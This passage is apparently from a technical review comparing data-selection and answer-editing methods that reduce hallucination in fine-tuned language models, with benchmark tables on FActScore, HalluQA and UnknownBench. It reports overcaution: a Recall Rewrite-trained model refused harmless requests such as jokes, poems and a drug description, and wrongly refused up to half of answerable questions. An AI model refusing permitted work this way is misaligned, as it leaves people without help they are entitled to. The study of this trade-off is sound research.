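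Nuggets requires a lot of compute because it runs every candidate through every task. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) estimates that Alpaca requires about 52 million model runs. It also notes that the test tasks are a random sample of Alpaca, so some of the answers treated as correct are poor.

### Why a high score can favour unknown facts

None of these four methods checks whether the base model can recall the facts in an answer. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* that quality selectors may even increase hallucination, because highly rated answers often contain expert detail that the base model never learned. They do not measure how often this happens, but the IFD formula shows how it could happen.

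The IFD score of the training answer that says a minor folk singer was born in Leeds depends on whether the base model learned about her in pretraining. If it did, the question makes "Leeds" much easier to predict and the score is low. If it didn't, the question helps much less and the score is closer to 1. Selecting examples with high scores would therefore tend to keep this one when the fact is new to the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that a modern base model has already learned most of what it needs and only has to learn to follow instructions, but that assumption fails when the model hasn't learned the fact in the answer.

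The effect on a real dataset is harder to predict. In the top 5 percent of Alpaca by IFD, the most common requests are to write stories, generate lists and explain concepts, while the bottom 5 percent are mostly requests to rewrite or edit sentences. The top group therefore mixes explanations, which contain many facts about the world, with stories, which contain few.

Filtering by a stronger model's grades may have the opposite effect. *FiNE* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models tend to give complex examples lower scores because their answers are more often inaccurate or unhelpful. An accuracy filter could therefore remove some of the expert detail that worries Si and colleagues. Too much complexity may also be harmful in itself. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) found that moderately complex instructions reduced hallucination in LLaMA 7B, while overly complex ones increased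 it.

The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reported that carefully selected instruction data reduced hallucination in experiments. The IFD results do not clearly support this. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, LLaMA 7B scored 38.3 after training on the selected 5 percent of Alpaca and 39.6 after training on all of it. With the selected data, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse and Llama 2 13B slightly better.

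### How NOVA estimates familiarity

Si and colleagues developed NOVA to select examples that are both good and familiar to the base model. For each prompt in the dataset, the base model writes ten answers, with enough randomness that they can differ. NOVA then checks whether those answers agree with one another and with the training answer.

To measure agreement among the ten, it represents each answer as a vector, taken from the model's internal activations at the answer's last token. If the model knows the subject, its answers should mean similar things and their vectors should lie close together. NOVA treats the vectors as samples from a multivariate normal distribution and calculates the distribution's entropy, a measure of spread:

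*F*_ins(*q*) = ½ log det Σ + *G*, where *G* = (*d* / 2)(log 2π + 1)

Here *q* is the prompt, Σ is the covariance matrix of the ten vectors and *d* is the number of dimensions. A higher value means the answers differ more and the prompt is less familiar.

Si and colleagues then mistakenly rewrite ½ log det Σ as ½ Σ*ᵢ λᵢ*, half the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the correct term is ½ Σ*ᵢ* log *λᵢ*. As the vectors for the ten answers converge, the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total variance, falls to zero, while the sum of their logarithms falls without limit. Si and colleagues say that *F*_ins approaches *G* for a familiar prompt, which fits the mistaken formula but not the entropy.

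Correcting the logarithm does not make the formula usable. Ten vectors can produce at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, but the vectors from Llama 3 (8B), the main model in the experiments, have 4,096 dimensions, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Adding a small constant to each eigenvalue would solve this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. The formula as printed is always defined, but *G* is about 5,800 in 4,096 dimensions, so *F*_ins would hardly vary between prompts unless the total variance was in the thousands. Anyone who wants to reproduce NOVA would have to work from the code.

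To compare answers, NOVA uses a separate language model to test whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. It puts two of the ten answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. It then applies the same test between the training answer and each of the ten, and assigns the training answer to the cluster with the largest share of matches. The match score, *F*_res, is that cluster's share of the ten answers. For example, if the clusters have six, three and one members, and the training answer matches five of the six and none of the others, the score is 0.6. If the training answer matches nothing, the score should be close to zero, but the published rule would still assign it to a cluster, so the program needs a special case.

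Familiarity is the match score divided by the spread, *F*_res(*r*) / *F*_ins(*q*), where *r* is the training answer. (The paper's formula swaps *q* and *r*.) Because true entropy can be negative, this division could also give better matches lower familiarity.

NOVA also ranks every example by quality, using a small model trained on the same expert revisions as CaR's. It averages this rank with the example's familiarity rank and keeps the examples with the best averages.

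NOVA's familiarity filter penalises open-ended requests as well as unknown facts. The example it rates most familiar in Alpaca asks for the opposite of "assured" and gives the answer "Doubtful". The example it rates least familiar asks for five songs for a summer party. The base model may well know all five songs, but there are thousands of reasonable lists, so its ten answers would rarely match one another or the training answer.

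### The comparison on Alpaca

Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B) on all of Alpaca and on the subsets chosen by each method, for three epochs each. They had each model write 500 biographies and calculated its FActScore. No model refused to write a biography, so how refusals are treated does not affect the scores. They also tested the models on questions accompanied by retrieved passages, and on MT-Bench, whose grades they report on a scale of 100.

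| Training data | FActScore | Claims per biography | Questions with passages | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.4 | 17.1 | 39.9 | 51.9 |
| IFD, 5% kept | 48.1 | 21.0 | 41.4 | 60.1 |
| CaR, 5% kept | 47.9 | 16.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 |
| Nuggets, 5% kept | 48.2 | 18.3 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
| NOVA, 5% kept | 50.3 | 17.9 | 44.8 | 60.5 |
| IFD, 15% kept | 42.2 | 19.4 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| CaR, 15% kept | 43.9 | 20.9 | 44.3 | 57.4 |
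| Nuggets, 15% kept | 44.3 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| NOVA, 15% kept | 45.9 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 57.2 |

Training on 5 percent of the data, chosen by any of the four methods, gave better results than training on the full dataset. IFD, CaR and Nuggets scored within 0.3 points of one another on FActScore, although they measure different things. NOVA scored about 2 points higher than those three. It also had the highest score on LongFact, which tests long descriptions of objects and concepts, at 87.6 compared with 83.1 for the full dataset. Si and colleagues also tried two preference-training methods for comparison, which reached FActScores of 47.2 and 48.3 but lowered MT-Bench scores.

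A higher FActScore did not always mean fewer unsupported claims. The model trained on the 10 percent of Alpaca that Nuggets selected had a FActScore of 45.8, which is 3.4 points above the model trained on the full dataset, but its biographies averaged 27.1 claims. That works out to roughly 12 supported and 15 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 7 and 10 for the full dataset. NOVA's 5 percent selection produced about 9 supported and 9 unsupported claims.

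Keeping 15 percent of the data instead of 5 lowered every method's FActScore on the biographies, by 3.9 to 5.9 points, but raised every score on the questions with passages. Those scores are only a rough measure of faithfulness, since GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers and would also give credit for a correct answer that the model gave from memory instead of from the passage.

Si and colleagues did not test requests outside a model's assigned task. Their closest test checked whether answers to the questions with passages followed instructions about language, length, structure and keywords. Selection made little difference. The model trained on all of Alpaca followed 38.7 percent of the instructions, and the model trained on the 5 percent that NOVA selected followed 39.1 percent.

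### What happens with familiarity alone

NOVA's two rankings have conflicting effects. Si and colleagues tested each one separately on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the Alpaca dataset with answers from GPT-4, again training Llama 3 (8B).

| Training data | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| 5% kept by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| 5% kept by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
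| 5% kept by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity alone raised FActScore by almost 14 points, far more than any other selection, but MT-Bench fell by nearly 16. Adding the quality ranking restored the MT-Bench score but lowered FActScore by about 5 points.

This may be because the examples that rank highest for familiarity are mostly prompts with one short, predictable answer. A model trained on them gets little practice at writing, planning or explaining, which MT-Bench tests. It may also write shorter biographies that keep to well-known facts. The paper does not report claim counts for this comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the 14-point gain came from making fewer claims.

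Ranking examples by quality alone raised factual accuracy by less than 2 points. This small gain is consistent with the argument that good examples are not necessarily familiar ones, but it does not show that expert details the model didn't know limited the improvement.

### Would a random subset do as well?

Si and colleagues did not train on a random 5 percent of the data, so their comparison does not separate the effect of which examples they selected from the effect of using fewer. A smaller dataset contains fewer facts that the model doesn't already know, and gives it less time to learn them. With the paper's settings, three epochs take about 9,750 training steps on all of Alpaca and about 490 on 5 percent of it. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts late in training, so a run that is 20 times shorter could reduce hallucination much as early stopping does.

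The main results don't rule out this explanation. IFD, CaR and Nuggets don't measure familiarity, yet they gained 5.5 to 5.8 points on Alpaca, compared with 7.9 for NOVA. If random selection also gained 5 or 6 points, familiarity would account for only a small part of NOVA's improvement.

Other results in the same paper suggest that size matters less than that. The 5 percent of Alpaca-GPT4 chosen by quality alone was just as small but gained only 1.8 points. Si and colleagues also ran NOVA without randomness in the base model's answers, so the ten answers were identical and gave little information about familiarity. Training on the resulting 5 percent of Alpaca gave a FActScore of 43.2, less than a point above training on the full dataset. Unless these two selections were worse than random ones, shrinking the dataset alone brings only a modest gain.

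However, CaR scored 46.9 on Alpaca-GPT4 and NOVA's quality ranking scored 43.7, which is odd because both were trained on the same expert revisions. CaR's clustering may have raised its score, or differences of about 3 points may arise by chance. The benefit of keeping less data also depends on the base model. Raising the share of Alpaca kept by IFD from 5 to 15 percent lowered FActScore by 5.9 points with Llama 3, but by only 1.0 with the original LLaMA and 0.5 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.

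He and colleagues did include a random subset when testing for hallucination. They trained Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, on equal-sized subsets of the Chinese version of Alpaca-GPT4, selected at random, by AlpaGasus or by their own filter. They measured hallucination with HalluQA, a set of 450 Chinese questions, many of them designed to mislead. The score is the percentage of answers free of hallucination. AlignBench measures general answer quality in Chinese.

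| Training data | HalluQA | AlignBench |
|---|---|---|
| All of the data | 46.00 | 4.12 |
| Random subset | 47.33 | 4.19 |
| AlpaGasus | 42.89 | 4.29 |
| FiNE's filter | 47.11 | 4.40 |

Both filters improved general quality more than random selection did, but neither reduced hallucination more. The model trained on FiNE's selection got one fewer question right than the model trained on the random subset, and the one trained on AlpaGasus's selection got 20 fewer. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points on a test of this size, so AlpaGasus may not be worse than random selection.

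### Improving examples instead of only removing them

FiNE repairs some training examples as well as filtering them. In the first of its three stages, a language model grades how reasonable and difficult each prompt is and how accurate its answer is. FiNE keeps easy, reasonable prompts only if their answers are very accurate. It keeps difficult, reasonable prompts even if their answers are wrong, because the next stage can repair the answers. It also keeps unreasonable prompts with fairly accurate answers. Such an answer might point out that the question rests on a mistake, and training on it is useful preparation for HalluQA's misleading questions. A single accuracy grade tends to be low for unreasonable prompts, which might explain AlpaGasus's poor result.

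In the second stage, GPT-4 writes its own answer to each remaining prompt, compares it with the original and keeps the better one. The third stage adds new examples to make up for the variety lost in filtering. The finished dataset has about 15,000 examples, 10,000 from the original 49,000 and 5,000 new ones.

Training on this dataset raised Yi-1.5-9B's HalluQA score from 46.00 to 53.56, a gain of 34 questions. Three other models of similar size gained between 6 and 7.3 points. He and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, the model's 8.45-point lead over 01.AI's own chat version. That version scored 45.11, lower than the model trained on the unfiltered data.

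Filtering accounts for little of the improvement. He and colleagues removed the stages one at a time and measured 52.00 without the new examples added for variety and 46.67 with the filter alone. (Their comparison with random selection gives 47.11 for what appears to be the same filter-only model.) Better answers therefore added about 5 points, the new examples 1.6, and the filter about 1 point or less. Using GPT-4's answer every time gave 50.44, so keeping the originals that GPT-4 judged better helped.

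HalluQA also tests how models handle misleading questions, so these results do not contradict the experiments on unknown facts. Yi-1.5-9B improved by 9.7 points on the ordinary misleading questions and 11.6 on the hardest ones, but by 6.3 on the knowledge questions. GPT-4's answers may have trained the model to identify false assumptions. They could also contain facts that Yi did not learn in pretraining, and a test with biographies might show more hallucination as a result.

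### Screening by the predicted change in behaviour

Another approach is to predict how a training example will affect the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers do this with persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers find the direction for hallucination by taking the model's average activations for answers that contain hallucinations and subtracting the average for answers that don't.

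To screen a dataset, they measure how far each training example's activations differ from the base model's own along that direction. Examples with a large difference towards hallucination are likely to make the model hallucinate more, so a developer can remove them before training. According to the textbook, this catches problems that a language model can miss when it filters examples by reading their text.

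Like NOVA, the method depends on the base model, but it does not require ten answers to agree. In principle, it could keep the list of party songs and still flag a confident answer about an obscure singer. In practice, that would depend on how well one direction captures different kinds of hallucination. For example, a vector built from invented biographies might not detect answers that contradict a supplied document.

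## Removing unknown claims from training answers

When Si and colleagues selected whole examples by familiarity alone, their model wrote more accurate biographies but became a much worse general assistant. Editing the answers discards less training data. A developer who cuts only the unknown figure from the answer about dark matter can still train on the rest, including its structure and tone.

In most methods of this kind, a language model splits a training answer into atomic claims, a test sorts them into known and unknown, and a rewriting model turns the known ones back into fluent text. If too little remains to answer the prompt, the rewriter substitutes a refusal. The test is the hard part because nobody can read a list of known facts from a model's parameters. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of estimating what a base model knows.

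### Training on the model's own answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of the four papers, replaced human-written training answers with the base model's own answers, without testing any claims. This method relies on the assumption that a model mostly writes about facts it has learned.

The idea came from a pilot experiment in which the base Llama 2 7B model wrote 500 biographies as training data, once from memory and once using retrieved documents. Retrieval made the biographies much more accurate, raising their FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. Yet the model fine-tuned on the retrieval-based biographies was less accurate, scoring 35.7 compared with 37.9 for the model fine-tuned on those written from memory. Both models stated about 13 correct facts per biography, but the one trained on retrieval-based biographies stated 23.7 false ones and the other 21.8.

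That gap is small for a test on 183 people. The gap was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the retrieved biographies to its own, the model's FActScore fell to 23.5, with almost 35 false facts per biography. Training it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies raised the score to 41.6.

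For general instruction data, FLAME used a model to judge whether each prompt called for facts. Prompts that did not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, kept their human answers. For each of the others, the base model wrote ten answers, guided by five similar prompts with human answers. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised the FActScore of Llama 2 70B's biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. Correct facts per biography fell from 21.1 to 19.9, and false ones from 26.8 to 19.5. The model followed instructions about as well as it did after ordinary SFT. The untuned base model scored 53.1 when it had example biographies to imitate, so FLAME avoided a little over half of the drop in FActScore from SFT.

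The assumption behind FLAME is doubtful because base models also make things up, and training on these false claims could reinforce them. The method also loses facts in the human answer that the model knows but left out of its own.

### Three tests for a known claim

Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduce, adds a fact-check to FLAME. The base model drafts an answer and then expands it to about twice the length, so that more text remains after unknown claims are removed. GPT-4o mini splits the expanded answer into claims and compares each with passages from Wikipedia. A claim counts as known if the base model wrote it and the passages support it. This check removes errors the model learned in training as well as claims it made up, but a claim it guessed correctly would still count as known.

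UNIT-cut starts from the human answer and uses the base model's own probabilities. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, apply a measure called claim-conditioned probability (CCP). At each token *x* of a claim, they look at the alternatives that the base model considers most likely. Another language model sorts these into tokens that keep the claim's meaning, tokens that contradict it, and tokens that do neither. Then

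CCP(*x*) = *P*(same meaning) / [*P*(same meaning) + *P*(contradiction)]

uncertainty of claim *C* = 1 − ∏ CCP(*x*), multiplied over the tokens *x* in *C*

Suppose a training answer says that Paris has a population of 2 million. At the number, the base model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.3 to other numbers and 0.2 to words like "about". CCP ignores the last group because those words neither support nor contradict the claim, so the score for "2" is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. If the other tokens in the claim all score 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.625, or 0.375.

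In UNIT-cut, Wu and colleagues remove every claim whose uncertainty is above the dataset's 75th percentile, which is about a quarter of the claims for any base model. The training answers for a strong model therefore lose facts that it can state fairly reliably, while those for a weak model keep facts that it can't. CCP, the uncertainty measure, multiplies token scores that can only lower the product, so long claims tend to look more uncertain. The preceding text can also make a claim easy to predict even if the model couldn't have produced it without that text. Wu and colleagues use CCP only on prompts that ask for information, because it can misjudge reasoning and creative writing.

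Recall Rewrite, the other method from Becker and colleagues, also starts from the human answer, but questions the base model about each claim. GPT-5 mini lists the knowledge needed to produce the answer, including knowledge that the answer doesn't state, such as the three-line structure of a haiku. Opinions and everyday reasoning stay in automatically. For every other claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, the base model answers each one twice, and GPT-5 mini labels each reply as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The claim counts as known if it meets both of these conditions:

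- At least two of the five questions received a reply that states the claim.
- No more than two of the five questions received a reply that contradicts it.

The first condition guards against a question that gives away the answer. The second allows for vague questions, which can have several correct answers that don't match the claim.

One Open Assistant answer says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Of the base model's ten replies to five questions, seven stated this claim and three named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin). The three wrong replies were to different questions, and the other reply to each of those questions was correct. The claim easily met the first condition, since every question received at least one reply stating it. But three questions received a contradiction, one more than the second condition allows, so the rewriter deleted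 the sentence.

The same answer also depended on a nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596. Four replies stated this claim and the other six neither stated nor contradicted it, so it passed. The questions used to test it happened to mention Kraków, which left less room for error. The rule can keep a claim that the model gets wrong more often than right, because two correct replies are enough if the contradictions come from only two questions. This leniency may be useful, since Gekhman and colleagues found that facts a model recalls only some of the time make the best training data.

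| Method | Text it starts from | When a claim counts as known |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's answer | Always |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's answer, expanded | Wikipedia supports it |
| UNIT-cut | The human answer | Its uncertainty is not in the top quarter |
| Recall Rewrite | The human answer | The base model repeatedly states it when questioned and rarely contradicts it |

### More truthful, less informative

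Wu and colleagues tested UNIT-cut on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers to questions in seven fields, including finance and biomedicine. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 10 and 100 percent of the examples, with and without the cuts. In half the runs they added LIMA, a small collection of carefully written answers to general requests.

Truthfulness was measured by checking the atomic claims in each answer. GPT-4o judged informativeness by comparing each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA. The informativeness score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties, so 50 means the two models were equally informative. These are the results for biographies.

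| Training data | Truthfulness, original answers | Truthfulness, after cuts | Informativeness, original answers | Informativeness, after cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of LFRQA | 56.5 | 59.7 | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| All of LFRQA | 50.2 | 70.5 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| 10% of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 51.0 | 61.3 | 34.7 | 23.0 |
| All of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 46.8 | 64.3 | 26.3 | 12.8 |

With the original answers, training on all of LFRQA instead of a tenth of it lowered truthfulness by 4 to 6 points. With unfamiliar claims removed from the answers to the same prompts, the larger dataset made the model more truthful. This contrast is better evidence that the unfamiliar claims were responsible than the drop alone, which could have come from the additional training.

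Removing unknown claims lowered informativeness in every run with Llama. Adding LIMA did the opposite, making the model more informative and less truthful. Some of that gain in informativeness comes from the test itself, because a model trained partly on LIMA will resemble the LIMA model it is compared with and so score closer to 50.

The trade-off was weaker in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The cuts again improved truthfulness in every run, though usually by a smaller amount, and informativeness rose in 11 of 16 comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that the same data contains more facts unfamiliar to weaker models, so cutting helps them more. They also propose keeping the full answers and adding notes about uncertain claims.

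### The four methods on one dataset

Becker and colleagues applied all four methods to the same 3,468 Open Assistant examples and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version with the same settings. The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training method | Refusals | FActScore | Percentage supported | Supported claims | False claims (approximate) |
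|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 76.4 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

FLAME did not help the 4-billion-parameter model, which probably knows less and invents more in its own answers than the 70-billion-parameter model Lin and colleagues used. Checking the smaller model's answers against Wikipedia did reduce false claims. Expanding the drafts was also important. Without that step, Evidence Rewrite produced only 2,453 supported claims, and 37.8 percent of its claims were supported.

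UNIT-cut removed almost a third of the false claims and almost none of the supported ones. On WildHalu, the broader benchmark, it raised the share of claims that were supported from 76.6 to 81.2 percent and slightly increased their number. Recall Rewrite reached 84.2 percent on WildHalu, but with 55 refusals and about a quarter fewer supported claims than standard SFT. UNIT-cut looks like the better choice for a developer who wants to maintain coverage.

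### How much of the gain comes from refusing

Recall Rewrite scored 42.3 points higher than standard SFT on FActScore for biographies, but only 18.8 points higher when refusals are excluded. This version of FActScore counts each refusal as fully supported, so Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals out of 500 answers contribute 252 × 100 / 500 = 50.4 of its 76.4 points. The other 26 points come from 248 biographies, which average 26 × 500 / 248 = 52.4. Standard SFT refused four times, and its remaining biographies average 33.6.

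Even 18.8 points overstates the Recall Rewrite model's advantage, because the two averages cover different people. The Recall Rewrite model mostly refused to write about obscure figures. The standard SFT model wrote biographies of 248 people whom the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of those biographies fewer than 40 percent of the claims were true. One of these 224 described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision.

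Both models wrote biographies of the other 248 people. Standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 48.5 percent of its claims were supported. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, so 56.3 percent were supported. Recall Rewrite was about 8 points more accurate, and its biographies were noticeably shorter.

The refusals were still useful. By refusing those 248 biographies, the model avoided about 5,100 false claims and lost about 1,400 true ones. In the biographies it did write, it made about 1,900 fewer false claims and 1,100 fewer true ones. Refusing therefore lost fewer true claims per false claim avoided than the changes in the written biographies did, but it left half the requests unanswered, which some developers may not be able to accept.

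Much of this caution came from refusals in the training data. The rewriter had replaced 302 of the answers with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." Becker and colleagues also trained a model with the same claim filter but only 100 refusals. This model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. It made 2,989 supported claims, which were only 43.9 percent of its total. UNIT-cut had both more supported claims and a higher percentage of them, so much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut on biographies depended on the extra refusals.

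They also tried stricter and looser rules with 100 refusals. A stricter rule, which required two correct replies to each of three questions, kept 53.6 percent of the claims that depend on knowledge, compared with 79.4 percent under the usual rule. On biographies, the resulting model made more supported claims (3,198) than under the usual rule, and a larger percentage of its claims were supported (49.8 percent). On WildHalu, both measures were worse. A looser rule, which ignored contradictions, kept more claims. The resulting model made more supported claims on both benchmarks, but a smaller percentage of its claims were supported.

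### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods change the length of the answers and the number of refusals as well as the facts. To isolate the effect of the facts, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims the answers kept. One kept only known claims, one only unknown claims, and one equal numbers of both.

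| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Percentage supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

Training on half-clean answers made the model hardly more accurate than training on answers with only unknown claims. On WildHalu, 78.7 percent of its claims were supported after training on the half-clean set, compared with 79.0 percent for the unknown set and 84.7 percent for the fully known set. Partial cleaning may therefore achieve little, although three training sets are too few to show where the benefit begins. Some of the 12-point gap on biographies must come from the 214 refusals, which probably removed many of the hardest biographies from the average.

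It is more surprising that only the model with clean answers learned to refuse often, even though all three models trained on 302 refusals. A likely reason is Kang and colleagues' finding that refusals in the training data have to be paired with unfamiliar questions. In the two mixed sets, many ordinary answers also contained unfamiliar claims, so unfamiliarity was a poor guide to whether the model should answer or refuse.

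The share of known claims cannot be the whole explanation, however. By the same test, about 79 percent of the knowledge-dependent claims in the unedited Open Assistant answers are known, yet after standard SFT on those answers, only 36.0 percent of the model's claims were supported, a lower share than for the model trained on unknown claims alone. The unedited data had longer answers, more examples and none of the added refusals, and any of these could explain the lower share. Becker and colleagues note that they did not control the number of claims per answer, and they ran this test on only one base model.

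### Compared with further training

Most released models go through more training after SFT. The Allen Institute for AI published a copy of its open model OLMo 3 7B after each training stage, so researchers can see what the later stages contribute. After SFT, the institute used DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks of whether answers are correct. Becker and colleagues compared these copies with two models they fine-tuned from the same base model on Open Assistant.

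| OLMo 3 7B model | Biographies refused | Supported claims, biographies | Percentage supported, biographies | Percentage supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3 | 77.9 |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3 | 82.7 |

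Recall Rewrite, using about 3,500 examples, was more accurate on WildHalu than any of the official versions. On biographies, the final official model did better. It refused almost twice as often but still made more supported claims in total, about 18 per biography compared with 10.

Alibaba's own version of Qwen 3 4B likewise refused about as many biographies as the Recall Rewrite model but made 6,100 supported claims in the rest. A model can therefore refuse obscure requests and still write detailed answers to the others. The official models' training data and methods differ too much for the comparison to show which part of them was responsible. Nobody has yet tested whether Recall Rewrite would help a model that also goes through the later training stages.

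### Questions that have no answer

UnknownBench has three sections. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA rest on false premises, those in NEC ask about invented concepts, and those in RefuNQ are real questions with some nouns replaced by made-up ones. The table compares standard SFT with Recall Rewrite on Qwen 3 4B. Becker and colleagues report precision and recall, and the last column can be calculated from these because each section has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

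| Section and model | Precision of refusals | Recall of refusals | F1 | Answerable questions refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA, standard SFT | 83.1 | 56.6 | 67.4 | 12% |
| FalseQA, Recall Rewrite | 74.0 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 23% |
| NEC, standard SFT | 79.0 | 43.9 | 56.4 | 12% |
| NEC, Recall Rewrite | 71.4 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 27% |
| RefuNQ, standard SFT | 67.7 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 24% |
| RefuNQ, Recall Rewrite | 62.6 | 79.1 | 69.9 | 47% |

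Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 of the four methods in every section, but it roughly doubled the rate of wrongful refusals. On RefuNQ, it refused almost half of the questions that had an answer. This tradeoff would be worse in real use, where unanswerable questions are rarer. Even at its rates on NEC, where it did best, Recall Rewrite would make about 22 more correct refusals and 134 more wrongful ones than standard SFT on a set of 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable.

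UNIT-cut, which trains on few refusals, raised recall on FalseQA and RefuNQ but lowered it to 37.7 percent on NEC.

### Refusing to tell a joke

Recall Rewrite had little effect on general ability. Across four benchmarks of coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions, the average score fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The model did slightly better on coding and misconceptions and slightly worse on arithmetic and instruction following.

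The arithmetic score fell by 2.3 points, but none of the model's 1,319 answers was a refusal. Becker and colleagues found ordinary mistakes, such as calculating a tip but not adding it to the bill, and attributed the difference to chance variation in training.

Instruction following fell by 3.2 points because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps. Asked for a short joke about a man who works at the US tax agency, it replied that it did not have enough information. On the 504 prompts it answered without any refusal, it did as well as the model trained with standard SFT.

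The rewriter had put similar refusals into the training data. It refused "Tell me a funny joke!", a request for a text-character drawing of a cat in a hat, and a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza, although the filter had removed no claims from the original answer to the puzzle. Of the 302 refusals, seven replaced answers that had lost no claims, and another 107 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of the claims that depend on knowledge. More than half of these 114 doubtful refusals replaced answers containing code. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to refuse when the filter has removed nothing, but that would prevent only seven of the 114.

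### Mistakes in the editing, and what it costs

Some edits successfully remove an unknown claim but make the answer less useful. One Open Assistant answer bases its estimate of how much wood a woodchuck would chuck on the fact that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. That figure was an unknown claim for the base model, so the rewritten answer gives the amount as "a modest amount of wood". Training on many such answers may make a model's own answers vague.

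The filter also removed some claims by mistake. Of the 8,199 claims it removed, 392 had support from at least six of the ten replies, like the claim about Warsaw. Another 1,575 had no contradicting replies. For example, the filter removed a definition of large language models because most of the base model's replies used "language model" or a similar term without the word "large".

The rewriter can also damage an answer that the filter has judged correctly. After the filter removed every claim about the 1993 song "What Is Love", the rewriter kept a question asking whether the user wanted to know more about "the song". When the filter removed one claim about the Rust language from a programming answer, the rewriter rewrote the code. Most of the data does not have such problems. More than a third of the answers that were not refusals lost no claims, and the median answer kept 97 percent of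 its length.

The finished model can also refuse questions it could answer correctly and answer questions it should refuse. It refused to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although the model trained with standard SFT made 21 claims about the drug, all of them true. It answered a question about Glaceon, a Pokémon it evidently had little information about, and made 15 false claims, compared with 4 from the standard SFT model.

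Processing the Open Assistant data cost $43.98 in fees for GPT-5 mini, or about 1.3 cents per example, not counting the computing time for the base model's replies. At that rate, a dataset of a million examples would cost about $12,700. About two-thirds of the fees went on splitting answers into claims and writing questions. A developer could reuse those claims and questions for another base model, but would have to repeat the remaining steps. Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for all of a large developer's training data and better suited to diagnosis. They say large datasets will need a cheaper way to estimate what the model knows.

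## Removing content that the source text does not support

For summarisation and question answering from retrieved documents, developers can check each claim against the supplied text, so they do not have to estimate what the base model knows. Many reference answers, the human-written answers that a model learns to imitate, contain claims that the text does not support.

### Why reference answers go beyond their sources

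People usually wrote these answers for some other purpose. A doctor who writes a discharge summary has met the patient, can read the whole medical record and may have changed a prescription that morning. When researchers later pair the summary with one note from the record, anything in it that the doctor knew only from elsewhere becomes unsupported. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* that such statements are usually not mistakes by the doctor. Radiologists cause the same problem when they compare a new scan with earlier ones that the dataset leaves out.

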